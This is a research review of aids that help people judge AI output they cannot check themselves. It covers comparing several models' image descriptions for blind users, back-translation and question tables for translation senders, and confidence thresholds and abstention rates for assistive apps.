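| What participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims that were fine | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
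| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

With a single description, 18 of participants' 24 flags (75%) were on incorrect or speculative claims, compared with 69 of 101 (68%) for the list and 91 of 118 (77%) for the merged version. Participants flagged four to five times as many claims with the list or merged version, but their flags were not clearly more accurate. The task also counted opinions as unreliable, and including them raises the figures to 79%, 80% and 88%. The merged version scores highest on this measure, but the 79% for single descriptions is based on only 24 flags and could easily be 15 points off.

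Finding many more errors at the same precision would still be a good result, since more flags often mean a larger share of false alarms. But the table doesn't show that participants caught a larger share of the errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Suppose a single description has one error and the nine have six different ones. Someone who catches half of the errors in either case will flag six times as many in the nine. A user who heard only one description would also never have encountered some of those errors. A fairer test would count how many errors users catch in that one description, with and without the other eight for comparison.

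The researchers also picked images likely to make models disagree, such as blurry photos and questions of taste. A drop of almost two points in perceived reliability may be right for such images. For a clear photo of a soup can, the same drop would make people reject good descriptions, but the study had no easy images to test this. Participants also knew that they were looking for unreliable claims, whereas someone who wants to know which can to open hasn't been told to look for them and is unlikely to spend four minutes on the answer.

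The models are also out of date. Newer ones make fewer errors and may disagree less often, which would shorten the merged descriptions. The remaining disagreements could be a better or worse guide to errors.

### Sceptical in general, trusting in particular

Before the test, the same 15 people rated the reliability of AI image descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then gave the individual descriptions an average of 5.78, even though the researchers had chosen difficult images. Similarly, the woman who half trusted the descriptions on Twitter would still have shared the skateboarder image.

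Researchers disagree about whether blind people trust AI too much. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen reader users and found that they treated all information as tentative, whether it came from an AI tool or a sighted helper, and updated their understanding as they learned more. Tang and colleagues argue that although early research suggested over-trust, distrust has become more common as people have recognised the limits of AI.

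Both findings can be true, because people can be sceptical without knowing which sentence to doubt. Participants in the grocery study by Hong and Kacorri still missed about half of the app's errors. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes only repeats what people like those in the interviews already know. But when two descriptions disagree about the shape of the bottle, users know to doubt that detail and can check it by picking the bottle up.

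### Percentages, words or model names

Once an app has compared several descriptions, it has to tell the user how much support each claim has. Chen and colleagues offered four formats, including one that leaves this information out, and illustrated them with a short description of a living room. The third column of the table gives the length of that description in each format.

| Format | How the coffee table sounds | Words | Ranked first by |
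|---|---|---|---|
| No indication | marble or glass or wood | 53 | 4 people |
| Percentage | marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%) | 59 | 4 people |
| Words | marble (moderately supported) or glass (poorly supported)… | 65 | 2 people |
| Named models | marble (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini) or glass (3 of 3 Claude)… | 89 | 5 people |

Participants who preferred model names liked seeing where the models disagreed and learning what each was good at. But the names and counts make the description two-thirds longer, and one participant complained of having to keep track of them. People who liked percentages found them intuitive, while those who chose no indication said the description sounded more natural without one.

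Words were the least popular format, and several people called them ambiguous. Their complaint fits the example, which labels the glass top "poorly supported" and the books on a shelf "moderately supported", although both appear in 33% of the descriptions.

Percentages have a less obvious problem, because they count omissions the same way as contradictions. The table top can't be both marble and glass, so 33% for glass means that most of the descriptions contradict it. The books also get 33%, but no description says they aren't there. GPT-4o mentioned them all three times, and the other models didn't mention them. One participant mistook an omission for a contradiction in descriptions of a map that showed how many Americans have ancestors from each European country. She flagged a correct claim about Romania because only some of the models had included it.

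A percentage also doesn't show which models included a detail. A detail scores 33% if it appears in all three descriptions from one model or in one description from each of the three models, although agreement between different models is usually better evidence. And a score of 56% for "marble" means only that five of the nine descriptions contain the word, not that the table has a 56% chance of being marble.

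These rankings reflect users' preferences, and Chen and colleagues did not compare how many errors people found with each format. MacLeod and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between numbers and words. Given so little evidence favoring any one format, a sensible default is the shortest one that shows whether models contradict each other or some simply omit a detail. For example, "Marble, or possibly glass. One model also mentions books" makes this distinction without numbers.

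Participants had clearer preferences about the overall presentation. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, and 13 said that the list of nine contained too much information. "List is way too much because you have to remember all of them," one explained. It is encouraging that they liked a version that made them more sceptical, since people often don't. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which sighted and other online workers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

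### What current products tell users

At least one widely used screen reader, JAWS, already lets users compare descriptions. Its Picture Smart feature sends a picture to services such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI*. Freedom Scientific, which makes JAWS, says the feature provides descriptions from two independent services so that users can look for discrepancies. Users first get one result and can then follow a "Get More Details" link to the full text from each service, according to the University of Missouri System's *How to Use JAWS' Picture Smart feature*.

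This is a short version of the list in the experiment. Two descriptions are easier to remember than nine, but users still have to find the differences themselves. They also have to open the link, so, like caption marks on demand, the feature mainly helps people who already doubt the description or who check everything important.

Microsoft relies on a document's author to check image descriptions. It explains that when someone asks for alt text in Word or PowerPoint, a model writes a description and returns it for that person to review. On Microsoft's newer Copilot+ computers, the software generates the text automatically when the author inserts an image. Salma (2025) announced in *Richer alt text in Word and PowerPoint, powered by generative AI* that a generative model would replace the older Azure Vision model, whose descriptions could be generic.

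A sighted author can check the description against the image, and a confidence score is no substitute for that check. But authors can easily skip the review when the text is generated automatically, and they may think a longer, more natural description needs it less. A blind reader who receives the document needs to know whether anyone checked the description. A label such as "AI-generated, not reviewed" would take about two seconds to hear and would be removed once the author approved the description.

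### Speaking up only when two models disagree

To limit extra listening, an app could also compare two models' readings in the background and mention the second only when it contradicts the first. The user would hear "200 milligrams" if both models read the dose that way, and "200 milligrams, but a second reading gives 100" if the second model read it as 100.

Comparing two models' descriptions catches fewer errors when the models often make the same mistake. Suppose each model misreads 10 out of 100 medicine labels, and both give the same wrong reading for 4 of them. The comparison would miss those 4 errors because the descriptions would agree.

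| | First reading right | First reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 6 | 6 |
| Models agree | 84 | 4 |

The app flags 12 of the 100 readings, and the first reading is wrong in 6 of those, so it catches 6 of the 10 errors. About 4.5% of the 88 readings on which the models agree are wrong, compared with 10% for one model alone. If the models shared 8 of their 10 errors, the app would catch only 2, and almost 8.5% of the readings they agreed on would be wrong.

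Agreement between two models can do harm even when it makes an answer more likely to be right, because a user who would have asked a pharmacist about a dose may decide not to. One of Chen's participants felt "pretty secure" about the claims the models agreed on. An app should not present agreement as proof, and for medicines it should recommend a second check even when the models agree. Designers can find out how many errors two models share by running both on the same few hundred photos from users and having a sighted person mark the mistakes.

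The alert could be a sound or a change of voice instead of a sentence. In Nowrin and Vertanen's reading-back experiment, people found more errors when the voice slowed down only for doubtful results, which suggests that this can work. Most of Chen's participants thought text was enough but were open to other signals. One strongly preferred text because she had struggled with a Seeing AI feature that uses sound to convey how dark it is.

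### Something to check by hand

All of these methods give users more words to help them judge a description. Touch can also raise doubt. Kim and colleagues describe ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore a picture by touch, layer by layer. The users became more sceptical of AI errors than when they only heard a description.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to maps. Their system, TouchingSpace, lays out the area around a chosen place on a laptop's trackpad. When the user's finger enters a building, the trackpad vibrates and a voice gives the building's name. The user can also ask a multimodal model about the map and might hear that the theatre is about 400 feet to the north-east. The user can then move a finger in that direction to check whether the theatre is there. Liu and colleagues also instructed the model to say when it lacks the information to answer. Fourteen blind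 and low-vision people explored a place that mattered to them and used the map to check what they had heard about directions and positions.

This check takes a few seconds, needs no sighted helper and doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. But it covers only claims about where things are, which the model already handled well. When Liu and colleagues tested the model before the study, it correctly answered at least 95% of questions about direction and distance, compared with 83% of all 393 questions. Users can't check on the trackpad whether the theatre is open on Mondays. The map and the spoken answers also use the same geographic data, so if the data put the theatre on the wrong street, the check will appear to confirm the wrong location.

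## Helping people judge a translation they cannot check

A back-translation helps the sender of a message, who can compare it with the original, but not the reader. Suppose a nurse writes "Do not take these tablets with milk" and the Spanish translation leaves out the "not". The back-translation would read "Take these tablets with milk", and the nurse would see the mistake, but a patient who reads only Spanish couldn't read the back-translation.

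Most of the experiments have tested aids for senders.

### Four aids for senders

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanting to share it with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they decided whether the Spanish translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They decided once from the English and Spanish sentences alone, and again after seeing one of four aids. Each participant had the same aid throughout.

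- *Error highlights* coloured the Spanish words that a quality estimation model considered wrong, with a different colour for each level of severity.
- An *explanation* from a language model assessed the translation in about 46 words of English.
- A *back-translation* from Google Translate put the Spanish back into English.
- A *question table* listed questions about the sentence, with one answer from the English original and one from the back-translation.

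Five bilingual annotators judged, by majority vote, that ten of the translations were safe to share and ten were not. Nine of the unsafe ones contained a serious planted error, such as a changed or missing detail. The last two columns of the table show how many times people changed their minds in the 360 decisions for each aid.

| Aid | Right before | Right after | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
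|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 52 | 36 |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 68 | 26 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68 | 28 |

(The published percentages and counts differ slightly, by less than one percentage point.)

Every aid significantly improved decisions except the error highlights, which marked words in a language that participants couldn't read. One participant called the highlights useless because they didn't show what the marked words meant.

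The explanation corrected as many wrong decisions as the back-translation did, but it changed nearly twice as many right decisions to wrong ones. These switches, which Ki and colleagues count as over-reliance, occurred in 13.3% of decisions with the explanation, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with the question table and 7.2% with the back-translation. This is likely because an explanation gives the sender a verdict, which is easy to follow even when it is wrong, whereas with a back-translation the sender has to compare two English sentences. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, since they rated the explanation, the back-translation and the question table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

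The group that saw the question table had the best final score, but it was also ahead before seeing the table. It gained 10.6 percentage points, about the same as the back-translation group's 11.3, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The study therefore gives designers good reason to prefer either the table or a plain back-translation to highlights or explanations, but not much reason to prefer the table to the back-translation.

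### Bad translations are harder to recognise

With no aid, participants correctly judged 73% of the safe translations and 51% of the unsafe ones, which is about chance. After seeing their aid, all four groups still did better on safe translations than on unsafe ones, although the difference was small for the group given the explanation.

| Aid | Right about safe translations | Right about unsafe translations |
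|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 75% | 55% |
| Explanation | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% |
| Question table | 85% | 69% |

Even with the question table, participants would have shared 31% of the unsafe translations. Whether a few of these were unsafe may be a matter of opinion, since on average only four of the five annotators agreed that an unsafe translation needed review.

Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a sender would normally see. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 translations are unsafe and that senders judge them as participants did. With no aid, they would share about 25 of the unsafe translations and hold back 254 safe ones. With the question table, they would share 16 and hold back 144, but they would still ask for about four unnecessary reviews for every unsafe translation they stopped. Senders might become less suspicious once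 they learned that most translations are fine, and they would then request fewer unnecessary reviews but share more unsafe translations.

### How a question table works

A language model writes the questions. One example in its instructions is the sentence "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold." Suppose the Spanish translation wrongly says the symptoms are very severe.

1. The model gets the English sentence and a list of the separate facts in it, namely that some patients have very mild symptoms and that these resemble a cold.
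2. It writes a question about each fact.
3. Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English, giving "Some patients have very severe symptoms, similar to a cold."
4. The model answers the questions twice, using only the original sentence the first time and only the back-translation the second time.
5. The app compares each pair of answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It shows the answers in orange if they are the same or very similar, and in blue otherwise.

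| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the Spanish, via back-translation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Very severe symptoms | Blue |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold | Orange |

The sender now considers one pair of answers instead of two whole sentences. One participant said they double-checked the phrase whenever the answers were blue, and another liked that the colours helped them catch cases where one side was mild and the other severe.

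The table can also miss things that a plain back-translation would show. All the questions come from the English original, so if the Spanish translation adds that these patients need hospital treatment, no question covers it. The experiment's tables averaged 2.65 questions per sentence, and any detail those questions don't cover also goes unchecked. A designer can avoid both problems by showing the full back-translation under the table.

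### Counting confidence as well as accuracy

A sender who is unsure may ask someone, while a sender who is confidently wrong will press "send". To capture this, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used *confidence-weighted accuracy*, and Ki and colleagues adopted it from them. For *n* decisions, it is

(*d*₁ × *c*₁/5 + *d*₂ × *c*₂/5 + … + *d*ₙ × *c*ₙ/5) / *n*,

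where *d* is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the person's confidence from 1 to 5. The best possible score is 1 and the worst is −1. Two people who each get one decision right and one wrong can have different scores.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | 50% | (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 |
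| Ben | 5 | 5 | 50% | (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 |

In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, this score rose from 0.19 to 0.39 with back-translation, from 0.28 to 0.49 with the question table, from 0.23 to 0.35 with the explanation, and from 0.16 to 0.24 with highlights.

The measure can rise even when decisions don't improve. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 3 scores 0.24, but the same decisions at a confidence of 5 score 0.40. An aid that only makes people feel surer therefore raises the score of anyone who is right more than half the time. The measure also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake is, so handing over a translation that could kill a patient counts the same as withholding a harmless one. Designers should also report plain accuracy and count harmful errors separately.

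### Doctors and discharge instructions

The second weakness matters for the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues because the aid with the better overall score let more dangerous errors through. The researchers asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese to judge Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions. For each sentence, the doctors decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, assuming an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

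All the doctors first judged the 28 translations with no aid. They then judged them again, 35 doctors with a back-translation and 30 with quality estimation. The quality estimate was one of three statements: that the translation was consistent with the source, that it kept most of the meaning, or that it kept only some of the meaning and missed significant parts.

The doctors' confidence-weighted accuracy (multiplied by 100) rose significantly with quality estimation, from 11.2 to 19.6, but hardly changed with back-translation, from 7.9 to 8.6. However, back-translation did better than quality estimation on the subset of translations that three bilingual physicians had rated as risky.

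| What the sentence told the patient | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have epilepsy; take these drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start these two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
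| Do not drink or drive on this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates were too high. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk, but the model rated two of these as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning, the middle rating. Only the other two got the strongest warning. One of them was the life-threatening translation, which may be why 80% of doctors rejected it. Both high-risk translations got the middle rating, which sounds reassuring but doesn't let a doctor judge whether the missing part is important, such as a dose.

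Back-translation helped doctors reject inadequate translations, but quality estimation helped them more when a translation was adequate. This explains how back-translation could catch so many dangerous errors without improving the overall score.

Which aid is better depends on how common risky translations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The researchers picked difficult sentences, so 32% of these translations were risky. A 2019 evaluation they cite found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Google's Chinese translations and 2% of its Spanish ones. When fewer translations are risky, unnecessary rejections make up a larger share of the mistakes. But when a doctor rejects a good translation, a patient who has already talked to an interpreter loses only a written reminder, which is much less serious than taking the wrong drugs. For medication instructions, catching even a few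 more dangerous errors can outweigh losing many reminders.

The doctors preferred quality estimation. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had used it gave it a confidence rating of 2.6 for clinical work, while those who had used back-translation rated Google's system 1.6. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. Designers who do so shouldn't use the quality estimate to choose which sentences to back-translate, because it would have missed some of the risky ones.

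### More confidence, but no better translations

In both experiments, senders could only accept or reject a translation. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, let senders reword the original and try again. Fifty-two English speakers saw screenshots of web forms containing a message, such as a special request to a hotel, and used a translation tool to express it in Czech or Estonian. The tool showed different combinations of three aids: a back-translation, red highlights on English words that seemed to have caused errors, and suggested paraphrases. Participants rated their confidence in each finished translation, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated its quality.

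Having a back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change quality. Confidence differed even more between single aids, averaging 4.15 with only a back-translation and 2.84 with only the red highlights, although average quality was similar (4.24 and 4.13). Across all translations, confidence and quality were barely correlated (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

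Speed may have had a similar effect. One of the Czech translation systems was a smaller, faster version of another. Participants were about as confident in its output as in the slower system's (3.73 against 3.70), although native speakers rated its translations lower (4.19 against 4.33). Participants made more attempts with the faster system, and seeing several versions may have reassured them.

Rewording the source text sometimes improved the translation and sometimes made it worse. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, which turned a good translation into an ungrammatical one saying that the card had become obsolete.

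Rewording can also change the message. When participants had only a back-translation to help them, their final translations matched their own English 0.33 points better than their earlier drafts had. But their English had moved 0.24 points away from the message on the form, and the translations matched that message only 0.10 points better, which could be chance. Some of this drift may be harmless, because the raters may have marked down any change of wording.

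### Errors that vanish and errors that appear

A back-translation passes through the translator twice, and either pass can go wrong. Suppose a sender writes "Take the tablets from the right box", where "right" means "correct". If the translator chooses the Spanish word for "right-hand", the patient will reach for the box on the right. When the Spanish is translated back, "right-hand" becomes "right", so the sender sees their original sentence and no sign of the error.

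A back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. A correct Spanish translation of "Give your mother her tablets" is "Dele a su madre sus pastillas", but "sus" can mean "her" or "your". The back-translation may therefore read "Give your mother your tablets", which would alarm the sender.

Better translation models should cause fewer false alarms because they make fewer errors in the back-translation. But they may hide as many errors in the original translation, or more. A model that is good at guessing the intended meaning of a garbled sentence may repair it when translating it back, so the sender sees clean English while the reader gets the garbled version. A designer could request a literal back-translation from a different model that has not seen the original. None of the three experiments tested this.

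### Why the three results differ

The difference is partly due to the tasks. In the experiments with the neighbour and the doctors, participants only had to reject bad translations, so it was enough to see that a translation was wrong. Zouhar's participants tried to improve the translation, which also requires guessing which English wording the translator will handle better.

There was also less to fix on the web forms. The finished translations averaged 4.19 out of 5, so much of the extra confidence was probably justified. Because the researchers measured confidence in translations that were mostly good, the study doesn't show that back-translation makes people accept bad ones.

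The errors also differed. Ki and colleagues inserted errors into good human translations, so a back-translation would usually show one clear change in an otherwise familiar sentence. The doctors read Google's Chinese translations after the same system had turned them back into English, and they probably had to separate real errors from a lot of awkward wording. That would explain why back-translation made participants better at recognising safe Spanish translations but helped doctors less with adequate Chinese ones. Designers should therefore test back-translation on the language pair and type of text they will use it for.

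### Two translations for the reader

Readers can compare two translations into their own language. If one version of a letter says "take" and the other says "do not take", the reader knows which sentence to ask about, though not which version is right. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Improving machine translation by showing two outputs*, and Gao and colleagues followed it up in 2015. Martindale and Carpuat (2025) report in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* that both studies found a second translation improved confidence and performance in translated conversations without adding mental effort.

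Martindale and Carpuat ran the most recent trial, with 26 US intelligence analysts. The analysts read translated Persian comments on news articles and decided which were relevant to a topic, such as opinions about the war in Ukraine. Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment, and the other 14 saw two, from systems trained on different data. For half of their tasks, the analysts also saw the output of an older, rule-based translator that works from dictionaries. Its output reads badly but ties every word to one in the source.

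Showing analysts a second neural translation multiplied their odds of judging relevance correctly by 2.26. An analyst who would be right 75% of the time with one neural translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. Adding the rule-based translation to a single neural one would raise accuracy from 75% to about 82%. Showing all three would give 84%, so a third translation brought no further benefit.

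Analysts with two neural translations were also more confident, and more confident decisions were more often correct. Most of them (89%) approved of having two neural versions.

A second translation helped the analysts recognise what a comment was about, but neither extra translation made a significant difference when they had to say whether the comment was positive or negative about its subject. This limit matters more for a patient reading a medical letter, who already knows that the letter is about tablets and needs to know whether to take them.

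The choice of material also favoured the second translation. Martindale and Carpuat included in every task at least two comments for which the first neural translation was potentially misleading and the second was adequate. A second translation would help less if both systems usually failed on the same sentences. The comments were also short, and they warn that comparing two long translations in neighbouring boxes may be too difficult to be worth it.

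### Key words make messages seem clearer

Another aid highlights the key words in a translated message. In *Same translation but different experience* (2013), Gao and colleagues had native English speakers brainstorm through machine translation with a Mandarin-speaking partner who was working for the researchers. Participants saw messages with key words highlighted, random words highlighted or no highlighting. When the key words were highlighted, participants found the same messages clearer and less distracting, and they also had a better impression of their partner.

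Highlighting is of doubtful benefit to a reader who needs to catch errors. The researchers hypothesized that it would make translation errors easier to *overlook*, so that readers could concentrate on the intended meaning. That is useful when the errors are clumsy and readers can still work out the meaning. When the translation is fluent but wrong, highlighting the wrong word could make the reader more confident in it.

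In *Leveraging Machine Translation to Support Distributed Teamwork Between Language-Based Subgroups*, Zhang, Owusu and colleagues (2021) used software to pick the key words, whereas people had picked them in the earlier study. Twenty teams, each with two English speakers and two Mandarin speakers, had to choose the best of four job candidates. Before the team meeting, the English speakers read a translation of the Mandarin speakers' discussion. The automatic key words changed how participants read the discussions and were associated with a lower workload, but they did not make the discussions easier to understand.

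### How thin the evidence for readers is

The three experiments with senders involved 190 people and measured decisions or the quality of the translations. The best recent evidence on readers comes from 26 professionals who were sorting documents for a human translator to handle later. The key-word studies relied largely on participants' impressions, and none of this research tested patients reading their own instructions. The museum visitors who knew no Spanish are closer to the users a designer has in mind. They followed misleading translations because they had no way to judge them, but that study gave them no help in doing so.

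Some of the senders' aids could be adapted for readers. Ki and colleagues point out that error highlights would still appear on the translation, which the reader, unlike the sender, can read. But the highlights would have to be accurate enough to rely on, and current error-marking models miss most errors. Explanations would have to be in the reader's language. A question table is harder to adapt because the answers from the source would also need translating.

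Readers in a conversation can at least ask the sender, if they notice that something is wrong. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) had 19 pairs of people negotiate by translated text chat, for example as a landlord and a tenant discussing repairs. Several participants learned only in the interview afterwards that they had misunderstood part of the conversation. Such cases were rare, but the translations involved were fluent and made sense in context, so these readers had no reason to ask. For errors like these, showing the sender a back-translation before the message goes out may help the reader most.

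### What translation products offer

Senders can already get a back-translation from ordinary translation tools. Mehandru and colleagues noted in 2023 that people routinely do this, perhaps because interfaces let them reverse the translation direction with one click. Senders then have to find any differences between the back-translation and their original text without help.

In a 2022 study, Robertson and Díaz found that users generally lacked helpful information for judging the quality of translations, even though translation was already part of phone keyboards, messaging apps and social networks. Products may have added such information since then.

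A designer could improve on the reverse button by automatically showing the back-translation whenever a message contains a number, a drug name or a negation, and marking the words that differ from the original. For readers, the app could produce a second translation and show it only where it contradicts the first on one of these details. This would keep long letters readable, but the reader would still need to ask someone which version is right.

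## Deciding when the system should not answer

A reader who sees two contradictory translations knows that something is wrong, but the wrong translation is still on the screen. Sometimes it is safer for the system not to answer, though the user then has to take another photo, find someone to ask or do without. The designer therefore has to decide how likely it must be that an answer is right before the system gives it.

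### A rule for when to answer

Write *p* for the chance that an answer is right, *b* for the benefit of a right answer, *c* for the cost of a wrong one, and *h* for the net cost of the fallback. On average, answering is worth *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*, and refusing is worth −*h*. Answering is at least as good as refusing when

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c* ≥ −*h*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*c* − *h*) / (*b* + *c*).

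(This is the earlier comparison of W and R with the fallback written out: W is *c* − *h*, and R is *b* + *h*.)

Here are two made-up cases in which asking someone costs a fifth of what a right answer is worth.

| Question | *b* | *c* | *h* | Answer if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is this shirt? | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 2 = 0.40 |
| What dose is on this label? | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 49.8 / 51 ≈ 0.98 |

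The app should name the shirt's colour even when it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, because bothering someone about a shirt also has a downside. It should read out the dose only if it would be wrong at most about one time in 40.

The threshold also depends on who is around to help. If no pharmacist is available until morning and missing the dose would do some harm, *h* might be 5. The threshold for the dose then falls to 0.88 because not answering would be worse than before, even though the reading is no safer.

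So far, *c* has applied to a user who acts on every wrong answer. If a user notices a share *k* of the errors and then uses the fallback, the average loss per wrong answer is (1 − *k*) × *c* + *k* × *h*. For a sighted person who catches 95% of wrong doses by glancing at the label, the average loss is 2.69 instead of 50, and the threshold is 0.67. A designer who tunes an app on sighted testers will therefore set the threshold far too low for blind users.

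### When the score is wrong

The rule depends on the actual probability that an answer is right, but the app has only a score. Suppose the app gives some dose readings a score of 0.98, but only 90% of them are right. Under the rule, the app answers, and each answer is worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 on average, a loss about twenty times as large as the loss from refusing.

Even the lenient threshold for shirts can fail. In the thickest fog in the test by Fauzan and Surya, the four overconfident models were right only about 25% of the time. An app with a threshold of 0.40 would have answered most of those questions, with an average loss of 0.5 per answer, compared with 0.2 for refusing.

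When using checked outputs to choose the threshold, the designer should look at the accuracy of answers *near* a given score, because answers above a threshold may be 98% right on average while those just above it are right much less often.

The designer also has to set the threshold for answering separately for each language. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested models on blind people's photos and questions, first in English and then in 34 other languages. One model, MiniCPM-V-2.6, fell from 72% accuracy to 31%, partly because it often replied in English. A threshold that works in English could let through many wrong answers in other languages.

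### Fewer errors, fewer answers

The made-up app in the first section read 100 labels and gave each reading a score of 0.98, 0.90 or 0.60. The last two columns of this table add up the benefits and harms at each possible threshold, first as if the questions had been about shirts and then as if they had been about doses.

| The app answers | Answers given | Wrong answers | Total for shirts | Total for doses |
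|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 100 | 12 | 76 | −512 |
| At 0.90 and above | 80 | 4 | 68 | −128 |
| At 0.98 only | 50 | 1 | 38 | −11 |
| No question | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The app does best by answering every shirt question but only the half of the dose questions it is surest of. For doses, that beats never answering by just 9 points, and one more wrong answer would lower the total by 51. Unless the designer has very good evidence for the scores, the app might as well send every dose question to a pharmacist.

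With real scores, the trade-off can be severe. Fauzan and Surya cite earlier research in which a model answered questions about images only when its own probabilities passed a threshold. When the threshold was set for a low risk of error, the model answered only a small fraction of the questions. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds on a single score are hard to tune. They instead adjust a few features of the model's internal activity linked to answering or abstaining. This gave a better balance than thresholds on one set of unanswerable questions, but thresholds did about as well when the right answer was missing from a list of options. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

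### Facebook's list of objects

Facebook's automatic alt text, launched in 2016, was an early and very large product that used confidence thresholds. It recognised about 100 things in photos, such as trees, pizza and smiles. Blind users heard a list that began "Image may contain" and included only the items that passed a threshold. Facebook set the thresholds so that each label would be right at least 80% of the time.

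The lists helped users who had mostly had no descriptions before. In 2017, Facebook's researchers reported on a two-week trial with about 9,000 users of the iPhone's screen reader. Those who got the lists found photos easier to interpret and more engaging than those who didn't.

But a list such as "two people, smiling, outdoor" leaves out who the people are and what they are doing, and users wanted more. The list also gave no sign of what the software had held back. If the list didn't include a dog, there might have been no dog, or one that scored just below the threshold. A blind user couldn't tell which, so had no reason to ask a friend about the photo.

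The thresholds also depend on whose losses the company considers. An offensive label embarrasses both the company and the person who hears it, but the company loses little when a user misses a harmless detail. A company that considers only its own losses will probably set the thresholds higher than its users would.

### How often models decline by themselves

Many newer apps have no threshold and rely on the model to decline to answer when a photo doesn't contain the answer. In the diary study, the app did so for about one question in nine.

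Karamolegkou and colleagues based their evaluation of 13 open models on a survey of 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used AI for visual help or would consider it. Inaccurate answers were a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to check what they were told. In one of the tasks drawn from the survey, seven of the models answered questions about videos that blind people had filmed. Some questions were about things the video didn't show, so the right response was to say so.

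| Model | Describing objects | Saying where things are | Questions the video can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2% | 63.4% | 7.7% |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9% | 58.5% | 12.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.7% | 63.3% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2.5-MPO | 67.7% | 59.4% | 9.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4% | 46.3% | 10.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0% | 49.7% | 13.4% |

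LLaVA-Video was the best at describing objects and the worst at declining to answer, so a designer can't infer one ability from the other. These rankings are based on average grades from another language model, which graded the answers on a three-point scale. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon", although the video didn't contain that information.

These models were small and are now old. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eleven models, several of them from 2026, on 300 questions about ordinary photographs. Half the questions could not be answered from the photo, for example because the relevant detail was too small or something blocked the view. The models first got only the photo and the question. In a separate test, they had to judge whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the photo.

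| Model | Unanswerable questions it declined unprompted | Unanswerable questions it identified when asked | Good questions it rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

The gap between the first two columns means that an app can get a useful signal by asking the model one extra question. Suppose 20 out of 100 questions from users are unanswerable. At GPT-5.4-mini's rates, if the app only passed the questions on, it would make up answers to about 18 of them. If it first asked whether the photo was good enough, it would make up answers to 2 but turn away 8 of the 80 answerable questions. If wrong answers and refusals are as harmful as assumed above, the check is well worth making for doses and still slightly worthwhile for shirts.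 With Claude-Haiku-4.5, the same check would turn away 49 answerable questions, and many users would probably give up on the app.

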